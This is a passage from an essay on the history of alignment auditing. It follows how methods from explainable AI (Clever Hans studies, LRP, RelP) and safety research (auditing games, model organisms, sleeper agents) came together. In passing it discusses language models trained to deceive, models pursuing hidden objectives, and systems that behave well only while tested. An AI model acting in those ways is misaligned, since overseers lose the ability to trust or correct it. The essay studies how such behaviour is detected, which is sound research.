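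A stand-in that works in training and fails elsewhere is very close to a Clever Hans strategy. But Olah worried about it because of the arrival of very capable AI, and the condition about deception has no counterpart in the horse classifier. The idea therefore already differed from the 2019 Clever Hans paper when it was first stated, before safety researchers had language models to work with.

Hubinger's 2021 proposal, *Automating auditing*, described an auditing game, with the eventual aim of having machines do the auditor's work. In 2023 he and three colleagues argued for model organisms in a post on the Alignment Forum, which Zhong and colleagues cite as the source of their approach in Pando. Hubinger then led a 2024 paper on "sleeper agents", language models trained to deceive, whose deceptive behaviour persisted through safety training.

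In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Nick Cammarata, Shan Carter and others argued that researchers can work out how the units of a network combine into small, readable mechanisms, which they called circuits. Much of the later work on features and attribution graphs follows this approach. Olah, Carter and Hubinger also co-wrote Anthropic's 2025 auditing paper. This shared authorship links the early proposals to the actual audit, and it is much stronger evidence of influence than a resemblance between ideas.

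However, this line of work did draw on explainable AI. Cammarata was also an author of the 2020 study of the CoinRun agent, which used Integrated Gradients, so safety researchers were borrowing attribution methods more than four years before the auditing game. Integrated Gradients came from researchers at Google, not from Berlin, and the safety researchers saw a use for it without needing SpRAy or the horse classifier.

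### What the reference lists show

Zhong and colleagues cite Anthropic's auditing paper, AuditBench, the post on model organisms, the sleeper agents paper and RelP. They do not cite the papers that introduced LRP and SpRAy, even though their best tool uses LRP rules to score the words of a description. They got LRP indirectly, through Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, who do cite the original LRP paper.

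The list also omits the sanity checks that Adebayo and colleagues published in 2018. Yet in Pando's analysis of the logit lens, Zhong and colleagues make a similar criticism, that a readout can look informative while mostly reflecting the input. We can't tell from the list whether they reached this conclusion independently or were influenced by the earlier work and didn't cite it.

One reference list is a small sample, and authors usually cite what they used rather than everything that influenced them. The story of Clever Hans is also well known, so an auditor could have had it in mind without citing anyone. An explicit citation would be stronger evidence than a missing one. The clearest citation so far linking planted-flaw tests to the safety community is in the 2023 trojan paper by Casper and colleagues, who credit Hubinger's 2021 proposal. The clearest comparison between the horse classifier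 and tools for language models is by Šekrst and Geld, but they made it in 2026, when the audits already existed.

Two reviews help explain why citations between the groups are rare. In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe describe how a community that called its work "mechanistic interpretability" formed separately from the researchers who already studied the internals of language models. They argue that the term marks a cultural division as well as a technical one. Their history covers language research, not heatmaps of photographs, so it supports the general picture but not the details. In the survey *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), Tilman Räuker, Casper and two others classified work on circuits together with methods from elsewhere in machine learning. They also called for more tests of whether interpretability tools help with debugging, and Casper later ran such tests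 with trojans.

### Where the two groups met

RelP, which combines LRP with attribution patching, is the clearest link between the two fields. Two of its four authors, Farnoush Rezaei Jafari and Oliver Eberle, work in the machine learning group at TU Berlin, where much of the Clever Hans research took place. They had already developed a version of LRP for another type of language model with Grégoire Montavon and Klaus-Robert Müller, who both co-wrote the 2019 horse paper. A third author, Neel Nanda, had introduced attribution patching in a 2022 web article.

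According to the acknowledgements of the RelP paper, Rezaei Jafari did the foundational experiments during MATS, an alignment research programme, which gave someone trained in the LRP tradition the opportunity to apply it to circuits. The German grant that supported RelP has the same number as the one that supported the work on counterexamples by Bender and colleagues, so in 2025 the same public money was funding both the repair of image classifiers and a tool that auditors of language models would soon try.

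Nanda also connects RelP to auditing through *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models* (2025), which Zhong and colleagues cite. He worked on it with Samuel Marks, the first author of Anthropic's auditing paper, so Marks and the Berlin group have a collaborator in common.

Anthropic published the auditing game in March 2025 and RelP appeared in August, so RelP could not have influenced the game's design. RelP's developers wanted a more accurate substitute for activation patching that needed less computation, and they tested it on grammar. They did not present it as a tool for finding hidden objectives or spurious cues. They describe explainable AI as the field that produced heatmaps, and mechanistic interpretability as a more recent field with related aims. Zhong and colleagues, rather than its developers, used RelP in an audit.

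The record shows that alignment auditing borrowed a tool from explainable AI, but auditing researchers already had the questions they used it to answer.

### Would alignment auditing have appeared anyway?

It is harder to say whether researchers without a safety motive would have produced alignment auditing if the safety community had never existed. We can't answer this directly from any document, so everything that follows is inference, but we can say which evidence would help.

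If someone with no connection to the safety community had built a test for concealed goals, for reasons such as consumer protection or certification, that would suggest that alignment auditing would have developed without that community. It would also support this view if academic researchers had moved towards such tests as soon as models became capable enough to need them. It would count against this view if the decisive steps appeared only in the work of people who worried about advanced AI, while others had the tools and used them for other purposes.

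The documents fit the opposite view better. By 2019 the Berlin group had LRP, SpRAy and a convincing example, and over the next six years it extended these methods to ImageNet, X-rays, foundation models and chemical safety tests. Safety researchers proposed audits for dangerous goals in 2019 and 2021, before any chatbot could convincingly hide such a goal. If they had only been responding to faults they had seen, they would probably have started later.

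Nobody else built an auditing game by 2025, but that is weak evidence that nobody would have built one by 2030. Until about 2022, few researchers had access to a model that could hold a long conversation, let alone conceal anything in one. Specialists in image classifiers had no reason to look for concealed goals, because image classifiers can't have any that matter. Once Anthropic and others were working on the problem, outsiders had less reason to start from scratch.

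The answer also depends on which part of an audit is in question.

Pfungst, Sturm and the Berlin group all looked for spurious cues for reasons other than safety, and any company that sells a medical classifier has a commercial reason to do the same.

Tests with planted flaws have several origins. Security researchers study backdoors because criminals might use them, and Adebayo and colleagues hid artefacts in X-rays to find out whether explanations work. Such tests would almost certainly exist without the safety community. However, the tests in which teams compete to find a language model's hidden objective can be traced through Hubinger's proposal. Casper and colleagues show that the proposal also affected tests of image classifiers, so in this case safety research influenced explainable AI.

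Safety researchers owe the most to explainable AI for its attribution tools. Integrated Gradients and LRP were both developed outside the safety community, and safety researchers used both. They may have managed without this help. Attribution patching multiplies a gradient by a difference, and anyone who trains neural networks has gradients at hand, so safety researchers could probably have found a basic version themselves. They are less likely to have developed the LRP rules that made RelP better, which took a decade of work by people with mostly different goals. Still, alignment auditing started without these tools. The teams in the 2025 auditing game relied on conversation, training data and sparse autoencoders.

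The safety motive seems to have mattered most in the search for concealed goals. An auditor has to suspect that the model might know what the testers want and give it to them for reasons of its own. *AI Safety Gridworlds* already included a test of whether an agent behaves differently when its supervisor is absent. Lapuschkin and colleagues cited that paper but understandably did not take up the idea, since none of the systems they studied could tell whether it was being watched.

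In 2015 investigators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software that detected emissions tests and reduced exhaust gases only while they lasted. The case gave inspection bodies like the TÜV companies a reason to worry about products that behave well only when tested, without any theory of advanced AI. If chatbots had begun to flatter their graders in a world without alignment researchers, a regulator might have compared them to Volkswagen's cars. But people wrote Volkswagen's software on purpose and could be made to explain it. A regulator guided by that case would look for an engineer to blame, and might be slow to consider that training had produced the deception without anyone intending it.
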